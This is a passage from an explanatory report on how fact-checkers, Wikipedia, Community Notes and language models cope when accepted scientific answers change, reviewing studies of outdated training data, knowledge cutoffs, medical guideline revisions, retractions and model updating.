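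Nobody has found an infected animal, and the authorities shut the market before anyone had tested the most likely species. Those who favour the lab-accident explanation point out that the outbreak began near an institute that studied bat coronaviruses, and that the institute did some of this work under safety standards they consider too low.

In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave a natural origin for COVID-19 an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. The experts clearly leaned toward a natural origin, but they were far from the agreement that would settle the question.

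US intelligence agencies are divided too. When they attach "low confidence" to a judgement, they mean that their information is scant, fragmentary or doubtful.

| Claim | US intelligence agencies | WHO advisory group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural spillover | More likely, according to the National Intelligence Council and four agencies (low confidence in 2021) | Best-supported hypothesis |
| Laboratory accident | More likely, according to the FBI (moderate confidence), the Energy Department and the CIA (both low confidence) | Cannot rule it out |
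| Engineered virus | Nearly all agreed in 2023 that nobody had engineered it | Found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation |

CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports the group's position on accidents, and The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025) reports its finding on manipulation. Deliberate release is less disputed, since the American agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

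The CIA was undecided until January 2025. It said that new evidence had not prompted its change of position and that both origins remained plausible, according to IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci*. The three agencies that favour a laboratory accident also disagree about which laboratory was involved.

The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) nevertheless presents a laboratory leak as the "true origins" of COVID-19. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence, released 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* and referred to the virus's "lab-leak origins" without giving a level of confidence.

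DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, went through the documents and found no intelligence assessment that reached this conclusion. In one document, a 2020 study, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory judged that the Wuhan institute had the means for such an accident. Even U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has long pursued the laboratory theory, acknowledges in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* that the study did not conclude that a leak had happened.

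PolitiFact in 2020 and the intelligence office in 2026 both announced more certainty than their evidence could support, but in opposite directions. PolitiFact was probably right that the virus was not engineered, and withdrawing its verdict did not make Yan's claim more likely to be true.

### Rules and records for corrections

Poynter's International Fact-Checking Network certifies fact-checkers that follow its code. Members must publish a corrections policy and explain how they handle major mistakes, especially those that change a conclusion. They must correct errors openly and do what they can to make sure that people who saw the original also see the correction.

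PolitiFact's dated notes and preserved text meet the demand for openness well, but reaching the original audience is much harder. For example, Kim's article on Fauci still lists the withdrawn fact-check as a source under its old headline, which includes the word "debunked". The code also deals mainly with mistakes that somebody has noticed, and sets no date for rechecking old verdicts. In its note on Yan's claim, PolitiFact still describes the removal as "pending a more thorough review".

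Fact-checkers can also publish verdicts in a form that software can read. ClaimReview, a standard format from 2015, is a short block of code in a web page with separate fields for the claim, who made it and when, the rating, the reviewer and the date of the review. For Yan's claim, the date fields would show 15 September 2020 for the statement and 16 September for the rating. A search engine can then display the verdict without interpreting the article.

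The ClaimReview format also allows for a modification date and a correction, but publishers have to fill these in, and a publisher who changes a rating normally overwrites the old one. Copies that others have already downloaded don't change. Google stopped showing these verdicts in its main search results in 2025, though its separate search tool for fact-checks still uses them. ClaimReview's dates make it a useful starting point for a record of each claim over time, but it records one reviewer's verdict, not the state of expert opinion.

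### How Wikipedia keeps up

Wikipedia's volunteer editors continually rewrite articles rather than issue and withdraw ratings, and the site stores every earlier version with its date. Under its sourcing rules, editors should support medical claims with systematic reviews, guidelines from major medical bodies and similar sources that weigh many studies, and should generally avoid citing single experiments. They should also prefer reviews from about the past five years, so a source that was acceptable in 2015 may not be now.

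A separate rule requires an editor who writes that most scientists hold a view to cite a reliable source that directly states this. Citing ten papers that share the view is not enough, because the editor would be making their own estimate of how many scientists agree. Under this rule, an editor could not have inferred a consensus from the scientists Funke quoted, but could have cited Funke's own statement that there was one.

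In 2021 editors debated whether the strict medical rule should cover the origin of COVID-19. They decided that a pandemic's origin is not medical information, but that the rule still applies to details such as genome sequences. Genome-based claims about whether the virus was engineered therefore need stronger sources than claims about what Chinese officials did.

Wikipedia's medical rule deliberately delays coverage of a new trial, usually until a review or guideline includes it. This protects readers from striking results that later fail, but it also delays results that turn out to be right. Old versions of Wikipedia articles survive on other websites and in the text that developers use to train language models, and these copies tend to lose their dates.

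### Community Notes

Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme, and did so that April. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, a system from the social network X in which users write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. Meta said that notes, unlike fact-checkers' ratings, would not reduce a post's reach.

A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X published its method, and Meta began with the same software, which estimates how each person will rate each note:

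predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the overall average rating. The software estimates the viewpoints from past ratings, without using data on anyone's politics. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support, so its helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note to the public only if its score reaches about 0.40.

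Under this design, a note as confident as Funke's verdict probably wouldn't have appeared on Carlson's clip, because Carlson's supporters would have rated it badly. The design could equally block an accurate note about vaccines and autism, because it tests for agreement across political lines, which shows only that a claim isn't politically disputed.

X normally locks a Community Note's status two weeks after someone writes it. If the facts change later, someone has to write a new note on a post that few people still read, and enough raters from both sides have to come back to rate it. Notes can also repeat a fact-checker's mistake after the fact-checker has withdrawn the verdict. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found in 2025 that notes cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested.

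Most research on Community Notes examines how accurate the notes are, how quickly they appear and whether they reduce sharing. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. The notes were no more than about a year old when the team collected them, so the study provides good evidence about new notes but little evidence of whether notes stay accurate when an accepted answer changes.

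## What do language models remember when the accepted answer has changed?

When PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on Yan's claim, it could edit its own page but not the copies that AI developers had already collected as training text. Training text can also contain outdated scientific answers, often in more copies than the answers that replaced them. Researchers measure the effect by asking models questions whose accepted answers have changed, without letting them search. The results depend partly on how recent a model's knowledge is, which the developer's stated cutoff doesn't reliably indicate.

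### Old pages in new collections

A single cutoff date suggests that a model knows every subject up to the same day. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested this with about 5,000 of the most edited pages on Wikipedia, which they saved as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

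perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Text that resembles the training data has a lower perplexity, so the month with the lowest average perplexity shows which version of Wikipedia the training data most resembles. Cheng and colleagues call this month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The same model can have a different effective cutoff for another source.

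For three early open models, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. For RedPajama it was mid-2019, although the developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023.

The old text came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, because other websites keep old copies. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it can miss copies that differ by only a few words or blank spaces. One training dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included its articles from other sites.

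Removing duplicates can even make a model more out of date. The developers of the early models deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When they removed the duplicates for a second version of one of these models, Pythia, its effective cutoff moved earlier because the older copies from the web now counted for more. Developers can therefore influence which version of a text a model learns best by repeating the current one.

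The models in this study are small by today's standards, so current ones may not lag by as much, but the cause of the lag remains wherever developers train on web archives. Ai2, the research institute that makes the open OLMo models, notes in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the gap matters most in fields such as medicine, where users may rely on the stated date to judge whether an answer is current.

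### What the stated date hides

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used news instead. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. After checking these by hand, they kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as when an actor died. The same model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used software to look for dates after which the average score changed sharply.

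| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable, since GPT-OSS-120B gave a date that was almost three years off. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops reflect stages of training, with less text in the later ones. However, the scores of a dozen models from nine companies first drop in February 2023. The companies are unlikely to have all changed their training data in the same month, so a shared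 cause is more plausible, such as harder questions about later events. The test also mixes all kinds of news, so it can't show whether a model's medical knowledge is older than its knowledge of sport.

A model can also contain information from after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may contain information about events a few months after that date even when its output states otherwise. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, therefore measure the cutoff themselves. They compiled 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and looked for the first month in which a model's accuracy had dropped to the lower level where it then stayed. That month varied between models, and the test located it more precisely for some than for others.

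Tests that use new share prices or interest rates show how recent a model's knowledge is. But a model may have learned a new scientific finding and still give the old one, which can appear on thousands of pages. A new share price or interest rate doesn't have that much text contradicting it.

### Cochrane verdicts that changed

Vladika and colleagues tested this with the 512 of 1,535 Cochrane questions whose verdict had changed. They gave eight models each question without any documents and asked for a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The models, all released between August 2023 and January 2025, were GPT-4o, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and two trained further on medical papers, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral.

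The eight models gave the old verdict in 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of their answers. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all of them rely on outdated knowledge.

The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. A program that guessed at random among the three possible verdicts would give the old one a third of the time. Over 512 questions, its score could fall anywhere from about 29% to 37.4% by chance. Five of the eight models are inside that range, and only GPT-4o, Mistral and DeepSeek-V3 are above it.

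A model's score also depends on which verdict it gives most often, because "not enough information" is more common among the old verdicts and "supported" is more common among the new ones.

| Way of answering | Matches the old verdict | Matches the new verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always "supported" | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Always "refuted" | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Always "not enough information" | 46.3% | 31.3% |

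A model that had learned nothing about medicine would still look outdated if it answered cautiously, or up to date if it usually answered "supported". Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored higher against the new verdicts than the old, by 7.4 and 2.9 points on F1, the team's main measure. F1 combines how often a verdict is right when the model gives it with how many of the cases for that verdict the model finds. But a program that always answered "supported" would also score higher on the new verdicts, by 4.8 points, so these two models may not have more current knowledge.

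Macro recall, another figure in the study, avoids this problem. It is the share of questions that a model gets right for each verdict, averaged over the three verdicts. Guessing without reading the questions scores 33.3% on average, however often each verdict is guessed. The eight models scored 35.3% to 39.8% against the old verdicts and 30.8% to 39.3% against the new ones, and six of them did better on the old. Those six gaps are at most 6.3 points, so any one of them could be due to chance. The models seem to lean slightly towards the old verdicts, but the larger problem is that they scored close to chance on both sets.

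The study has better evidence on why old findings might dominate. OLMo's training text is public, so Vladika and colleagues could search it for the title of every review in their collection. The later a review was published, the fewer times its title appeared, with few exceptions. On all 16,501 questions in the collection, the models' average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year. That decline began long before 2023, so a training cutoff in that year can't explain it. Recent reviews appearing less often in the training text could explain it, although recent reviews may also ask harder questions.

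The team also gave five of the models the abstract of the first result for each question from PubMed, an index of medical research. This simple form of retrieval raised the models' F1 scores by 3.2 to 16.2 points, but none scored above 42.2 out of 100.

### Guidelines that changed

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) present a test that is harder to pass by guessing. They collected medical guidelines, linked successive versions from the same organisation on the same topic, and used language models to find 721 differences between old and current versions. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question and named the set TempoMed-Bench. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible recommendations found in neither version, and "I don't know".

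Guan and colleagues tested 14 models, of which five are shown here. The remaining answers were "I don't know" or unusable.

| Model | Current answer | Old answer | Answer from neither version | Old answer as a share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 64% |
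| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 55% |

If a model chose its wrong answers at random, about a third of them would be the old recommendation. The share was more than half for all 14 models, and 84% for GPT-5. This is much better evidence that models retain superseded answers than the Cochrane test provides. Some of the excess may have another cause, though. A language model wrote the other two wrong options, and advice doctors once followed may sound more plausible than advice a model made up.

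GPT-5 still chose the current recommendation nearly five times as often as the old one. It dates from 2025, so the results don't cover newer models, which may do better.

Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at each model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because older guidelines have had more time to be cited, which fits the counts from OLMo's training text. So an assistant is most likely to be wrong about the guidelines that changed most recently, including some that changed well before its cutoff.

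When the question named the year of the old guideline and asked what it had recommended, the models' accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. Doctors need such answers when they judge an earlier treatment decision by the standards of its time. A model may fail because it never learned the old recommendation or because it ignores the year in the question.

The team took recommendations that had changed once and asked five models whether they agreed with the old and new versions in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated the change correctly would switch from the old version to the new one in the year it happened. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8% and the three smaller models never. Sometimes a model accepted the new recommendation for every year, even those before it existed, but most of GPT-5's answers followed no clear pattern. The test is demanding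 because a model has to answer all 54 questions in a case correctly. With a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would succeed only about 6% of the time.

Guan and colleagues then connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two sets of research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can search the medical literature.

| Model and tools | Accuracy on current guidelines | Change | Accuracy on past guidelines | Change |
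|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | | 27.4% | |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | −1.20 | 30.9% | +3.58 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | +1.10 | 29.6% | +2.21 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | | 37.7% | |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | +5.60 | 51.9% | +14.14 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | −3.15 | 43.6% | +5.89 |

The scores without tools are seven to nine points higher here than in the main test, so only scores within this table can be safely compared. With 721 questions, changes of up to four or five points could be chance, including all of GPT-4.1's changes and GPT-5's drop with Biomni. The team calls the improvements limited, which is fair on average, but GPT-5 made over a quarter fewer errors on current guidelines with ToolUniverse. In one failure the team describes, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly after a web search added other documents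 that may have conflicted with it.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Journals retract papers they no longer stand behind, for example because the data are unreliable. The retraction notice is usually a short separate text, while the paper, its abstract and the news stories about it stay in circulation.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. Thelwall chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, to give the models the best chance of knowing about the retractions. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up. GPT-OSS-120B described 82% of the papers as not retracted, compared with 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 70B.

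The journals had retracted all 161 papers before October 2023, which Thelwall considered early enough for the models to have learned of the retractions. That may not hold for GPT-OSS-120B, given the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured in September 2023. The instruction to answer from the title and abstract may also have lowered the scores, since the models often replied that the text showed no sign of a retraction, as if they had searched only that text.

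The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling an ordinary paper retracted. Given the titles and abstracts of ordinary papers from eight journals, they did so 28 times in nearly 49,000 usable answers. Across the three models, the answer "retracted" was therefore about 260 times as likely for a retracted paper as for an ordinary one (15% against 0.06%), which makes it a strong warning, at least for well-known papers. The answer "not retracted" is almost useless, because it lowers the odds of a retraction by only about 15%.

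Even models that correctly recognised a retraction often gave the wrong reasons for it. Gemma 3 listed fabricated data among the reasons a journal had withdrawn a famous superconductivity paper, but the reasons in the official notice are that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. A user who repeated Gemma's explanation would be accusing the researchers of fraud. An assistant should look up a paper's status before relying on it and take the reasons for any retraction from the notice.

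### What year a model takes it to be

An assistant also needs to know today's date to judge whether its information might be old. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can have two different answers for what year it is.

A language model's choice of verb tense indicates which year it takes to be the present. After the words "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", while after a year far in the future, "will" or "is" is more likely. The model's present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer the more likely choice. In 13 models that had not yet had any training as assistants, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

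The second is the year a model gives when asked for it. Before they were trained as assistants, two OLMo 2 models gave inconsistent answers, which averaged between 2011 and 2016 at different stages. Afterwards they consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the examples used for that training.

Neither a model's training cutoff nor the present year implied by its grammar shows how current its facts are. The larger OLMo 2 model's training data ended in December 2023, and its grammar implied that the present was 2024. But when van Adrichem and colleagues applied the perplexity test to the model, it best predicted the version of Wikipedia from September 2018.

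Developers often state the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with every year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model they had trained to use such a prompt gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The largest Qwen 3.5 model in the study always gave the stated year, and its tenses matched 53% of the time. Results for Gemma 3 models varied widely.

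Most of these years are far from the present, and the team counted only exact matches, so the test is harsher than everyday use, where the gap is usually a year or two. The team also didn't check whether models with an older implied year give stale answers more often. But the results show that a model can output the right date without adjusting everything else it writes to fit.

A model also can't tell from the date which recent events are real. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed four recent models genuine news from after their cutoffs and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models labeled 46% of the passages as fabricated overall, ranging from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 could likewise dismiss a true report that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, because every earlier announcement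 of a proof in its training text was wrong.

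## Does showing a model newer evidence correct its answer?

Developers can bring a model up to date on a scientific change in two ways. They can change its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or they can leave the weights alone and use retrieval to supply a new document with each question. Retrieval is much cheaper and works as soon as the document exists. Both methods often improve an answer without fully correcting it, and both can make a good answer worse.

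### How an update can fail

Developers can change the weights by training the model further on new text, or on questions and answers about the new finding. They can also use editing software that alters only the weights that seem to hold a particular fact. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warns that such edits can unintentionally change other facts and erase facts that rarely appear in the training text.

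A document in the prompt may conflict with the model's stored answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds of conflict. Documents can contradict one another, and a model's stored knowledge can contradict itself, so that rewording a question changes the answer. A scientific reversal can cause all three, because old and new papers both end up in the training text and in the search results.

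A model can repeat what it learned in training even when the question plainly contradicts it. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat sealed in a box has a 50% chance of being alive. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a version in which the cat is already dead when it goes into the box. GPT-4o still put the chance that it was alive at 50%.

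How often a model keeps its stored answer depends on the document it is shown. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments that seemed to disagree. When researchers swapped a name in a passage, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. When the passage was fluent, they followed it 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages, they gave the stored answer less than 3.6% of the time. Models are therefore more likely to follow text that is well written or plentiful, whether or not it is true. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on questions it could answer from memory, but 33.7% when the prompt included plausible text that conflicted with the right answer.

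Augenstein's group also compared facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint. Supplied text changed models' answers most easily on the facts that never change, which is the opposite of what an assistant needs. But the group had altered those texts for the test. In a later study with real web pages, it found that conflicts were rarer and models ignored documents less often than artificial tests suggest.

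### A test with revised medical guidelines

Medical guidelines make a good test because both the old and new advice are on record. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, used them to build a test called ChronoEvo. They started from the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench and kept pairs in which the later document directly revised the earlier one. GPT-5 read both versions and listed each clinically important change. It then checked the list in a separate pass, which cut 1,849 candidates to 1,709.

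The changes fall into 12 kinds. The most common is a new recommendation (541), followed by changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152), and the strength or certainty of advice (149). The rest are changed thresholds (116), wider patient groups (104), changes to monitoring (76), withdrawn advice (75), replaced advice (73), narrower patient groups (65), and changes that fit none of these kinds (17).

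Zeng and colleagues set up three conditions:

- **Full evidence:** the model gets the old recommendation, its year and supporting passages from the new guideline, and has to update the recommendation.
- **Prior only:** it gets the old recommendation but nothing from the new guideline.
- **Closed book:** it gets only the clinical topic.

They tested 14 models with full evidence. GPT-5 then judged, among other things, whether each answer got the direction of the change right, was clinically correct, and incorporated every clinically important part of the revision.

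A real change in medical advice shows how these measures differ. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised US guideline for thyroid cancer that has invaded nearby tissue and surgeons cannot remove. Doctors used to begin with routine whole-body imaging using radioactive iodine. The new guideline favours immediate external radiotherapy or systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body). The five answers below are invented, and the marks follow ChronoEvo's definitions.

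| Answer | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| For these patients, start radiotherapy or systemic therapy now, without routine iodine imaging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For these patients, start radiotherapy now, without routine iodine imaging | Yes | Yes | No, it omits systemic therapy |
| For all thyroid cancer, start radiotherapy or systemic therapy now | Yes | No | No, it drops the condition |
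| For these patients, do the iodine imaging, then start radiotherapy or systemic therapy | Yes | No | No, it mixes old and new |
| For these patients, do the iodine imaging | No | No | No |

A model that gave these five answers would score 80% for recognition, 40% for correctness and 20% for full incorporation. A stricter judge could call the second answer wrong for a patient who needs drugs.

The real scores were much better. Six of the 14 models are shown here.

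| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is 20.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.3 for Qwen3-4B. Some gap is unavoidable, because an answer that includes every part of a revision must also reflect its direction. The instructions probably widened the gap by asking for a concise answer, since the judge marked down important omissions. Consistent with this, longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully.

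Clinical correctness is a better measure of the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, was clinically wrong in 8.4% of cases even when given passages from the new guideline.

### What goes wrong when the evidence is there

Few of the failures came from keeping outdated advice. Qwen3-4B, which the team studied most closely, failed to fully incorporate the newer evidence in 41.5% of its answers but wrongly kept outdated advice in only 5.9%, so outdated advice can explain at most about one in seven of its incomplete answers. The others left out a condition, overstated how firm a recommendation was, applied it to the wrong patients or made some similar mistake.

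Old advice remained in answers most often when the revision changed a recommendation without discarding it. A model can miss a change between "should" and "may" more easily than a change of drug. Qwen3-4B kept outdated material in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty had changed, compared with 3.0% where the recommendation was new.

Of the 12 kinds of change, replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation. Qwen3-4B recognised 69 of the 73 replacements (94.5%) but fully incorporated only 30 (41.1%). With so few cases, the true rate of full incorporation could be anywhere from about 30% to 52%. The differences among all 12 kinds could be due to chance (p = 0.068), although replacements did significantly worse than withdrawals, which the model fully incorporated 72.0% of the time.

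The team also told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of conflicting older advice. Full incorporation barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. But clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and the share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, both statistically significant changes. The instruction is worth including because it's easy to add, but it mainly suppresses old advice and doesn't restore missing conditions.

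ChronoEvo can't show how much the new evidence helped, because Zeng and colleagues judged the meaning of answers only in the full-evidence condition. They also compared the wording of Qwen3-4B's answers with the new recommendation, and 90.2% of the answers were closer to it than the old recommendation was. The model therefore did more than copy the old advice, but some of the new advice might already have been in its training data.

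### Can a language model mark the answers?

GPT-5 found and verified the guideline revisions and graded the answers, so if it misread a guideline, it could mark a correct answer as wrong. To check its grading, two physicians assessed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts and settled their differences by discussion. They judged that 92.3% of the answers recognised the revision, 52.0% fully incorporated it and 79.3% were clinically correct. GPT-5 had put full incorporation at 57.3%, which was slightly too high.

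GPT-5 and the physicians agreed on full incorporation in 85.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If GPT-5's verdicts were unrelated to the physicians', both would be "yes" in 0.573 × 0.520 of cases and both "no" in 0.427 × 0.480, which adds up to 50.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.853 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503), or about 0.70. The physicians' kappa with each other, before they discussed the cases, was 0.76, so GPT-5 agreed with them almost as well as they agreed among themselves.

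The physicians' marks also show that the stricter measure matters. Incomplete answers were often harmless, but they included nearly all the clinically wrong ones. Of the 144 answers that the physicians considered incomplete, 61 were clinically wrong, compared with only one of the 156 complete answers.

Both physicians were surgeons, one orthopaedic and one cardiac, but the guidelines cover many specialties. When GPT-5.6 Sol re-marked Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was nearly the same, at 31.4 points. But OpenAI made both judges and the three top-scoring models, and a judge may favour answers that resemble its own, so a judge from another company would be a useful check.

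### Teaching the model instead

Changing a model's weights could avoid the need to find the right document every time. *ScienceMeter* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 15,444 research papers from ten fields, grouped into 5,148 sets of three on the same subject. Each set had one paper from before a model's cutoff, a later one to teach the model, and a still later one to stand in for future research. For each paper, a language model wrote one claim that the paper supported and one that it did not.

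The tested models had to judge such claims, and also to write a supported claim from a paper's title or subject. An answer counted as correct only if it was right and the model was confident, as incorrect if it was wrong and confident, and otherwise as unknown. The three measures are:

- **Preservation:** of the claims about old papers that the model got right before the update, the share it still gets right.
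- **Acquisition:** of the claims about new papers that were unknown, the share that become correct.
- **Projection:** the share of unknown claims about future papers that become correct, though the model has seen none of those papers.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, kept 86.3% of its earlier correct judgements about computer science after one kind of training. Another 4.1% became confidently wrong (distortion), and 9.6% became unknown (loss). Distortion is worse, because an unsure model can at least tell the user to check.

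Wang and colleagues report that the best methods preserved 85.9% of old knowledge, acquired 71.7% of new knowledge and projected 37.7% of future knowledge. These figures flatter the methods. Each averages the best result in four settings (two models and two tasks), and different methods won in different settings. The scores for computer science give these averages for each method:

| Method | Preservation | Acquisition | Projection |
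|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the new abstracts | 78% | 44% | 19% |
| The same, then training on questions | 83% | 46% | 22% |
| Training on questions first, then abstracts | 74% | 51% | 23% |
| New abstract in the prompt, no training | 56% | 66% | 36% |
| Training and abstract in the prompt | 55% | 61% | 32% |
| Best method in each setting | 86% | 72% | 38% |

Training preserved more of the old knowledge than supplying the document did, but conveyed less of the new. The poor preservation in the fourth row comes mostly from the writing task, in which Llama kept only 14.4%. Llama had to write a claim from an old paper's title with a newer paper's abstract in the prompt, and it may have written about the wrong paper. Removing the document from the prompt undoes that kind of damage, but not damage to the weights.

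ScienceMeter tests whether a model can add knowledge, which is easier than replacing it. A model scores well on preservation if it still knows what an old paper claimed, even if later research has refuted the claim. An assistant needs to remember superseded findings, but it must also stop presenting them as current.

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing replacement. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current recommendations from US cancer guidelines that it had rejected, using four formats. The best was the extended matching question, in which the model must match each of several similar cases to the right answer from a shared list. The team then gave the model 1,992 new cases and asked for each cancer's stage, which describes how far it has spread. A separate test, HealthBench Professional, measured whether the model had become worse at other clinical tasks.

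| Update method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | Other clinical tasks (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Matching questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple selection | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Simple retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
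| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

How developers present a correction during training matters. Training on similar cases side by side may help because the model has to learn what distinguishes the new rule from similar ones. The editing methods harmed performance on other clinical tasks the most, more than halving the score. Even the best version got over a third of the stages wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% with no special training.

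The study contains little evidence about reversals. Only about 50 cases would have a different stage under an earlier rule, and the matching questions raised the number correct from about 28 to 31. The advice that Qwen3-4B preferred to the current guideline also didn't have to come from an older guideline, so some of the training fixed ordinary mistakes.

Huang and colleagues also show that an outdated test can make a successfully updated model look worse. On lung cancer questions from an older set, the model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after training with matching questions, but only 43.8% of those questions still agreed with the current guideline. On liver cancer questions from the same set, 92.2% of which were still current, the score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%.

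### When the new document is wrong

A model that always followed the latest document would do well on ChronoEvo and badly on the open web, where some new documents are nonsense. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, showed how far this can go with papers from viXra, a website for research outside the scientific mainstream. (Its name is that of arXiv, the site where physicists post their papers, spelt backwards.)

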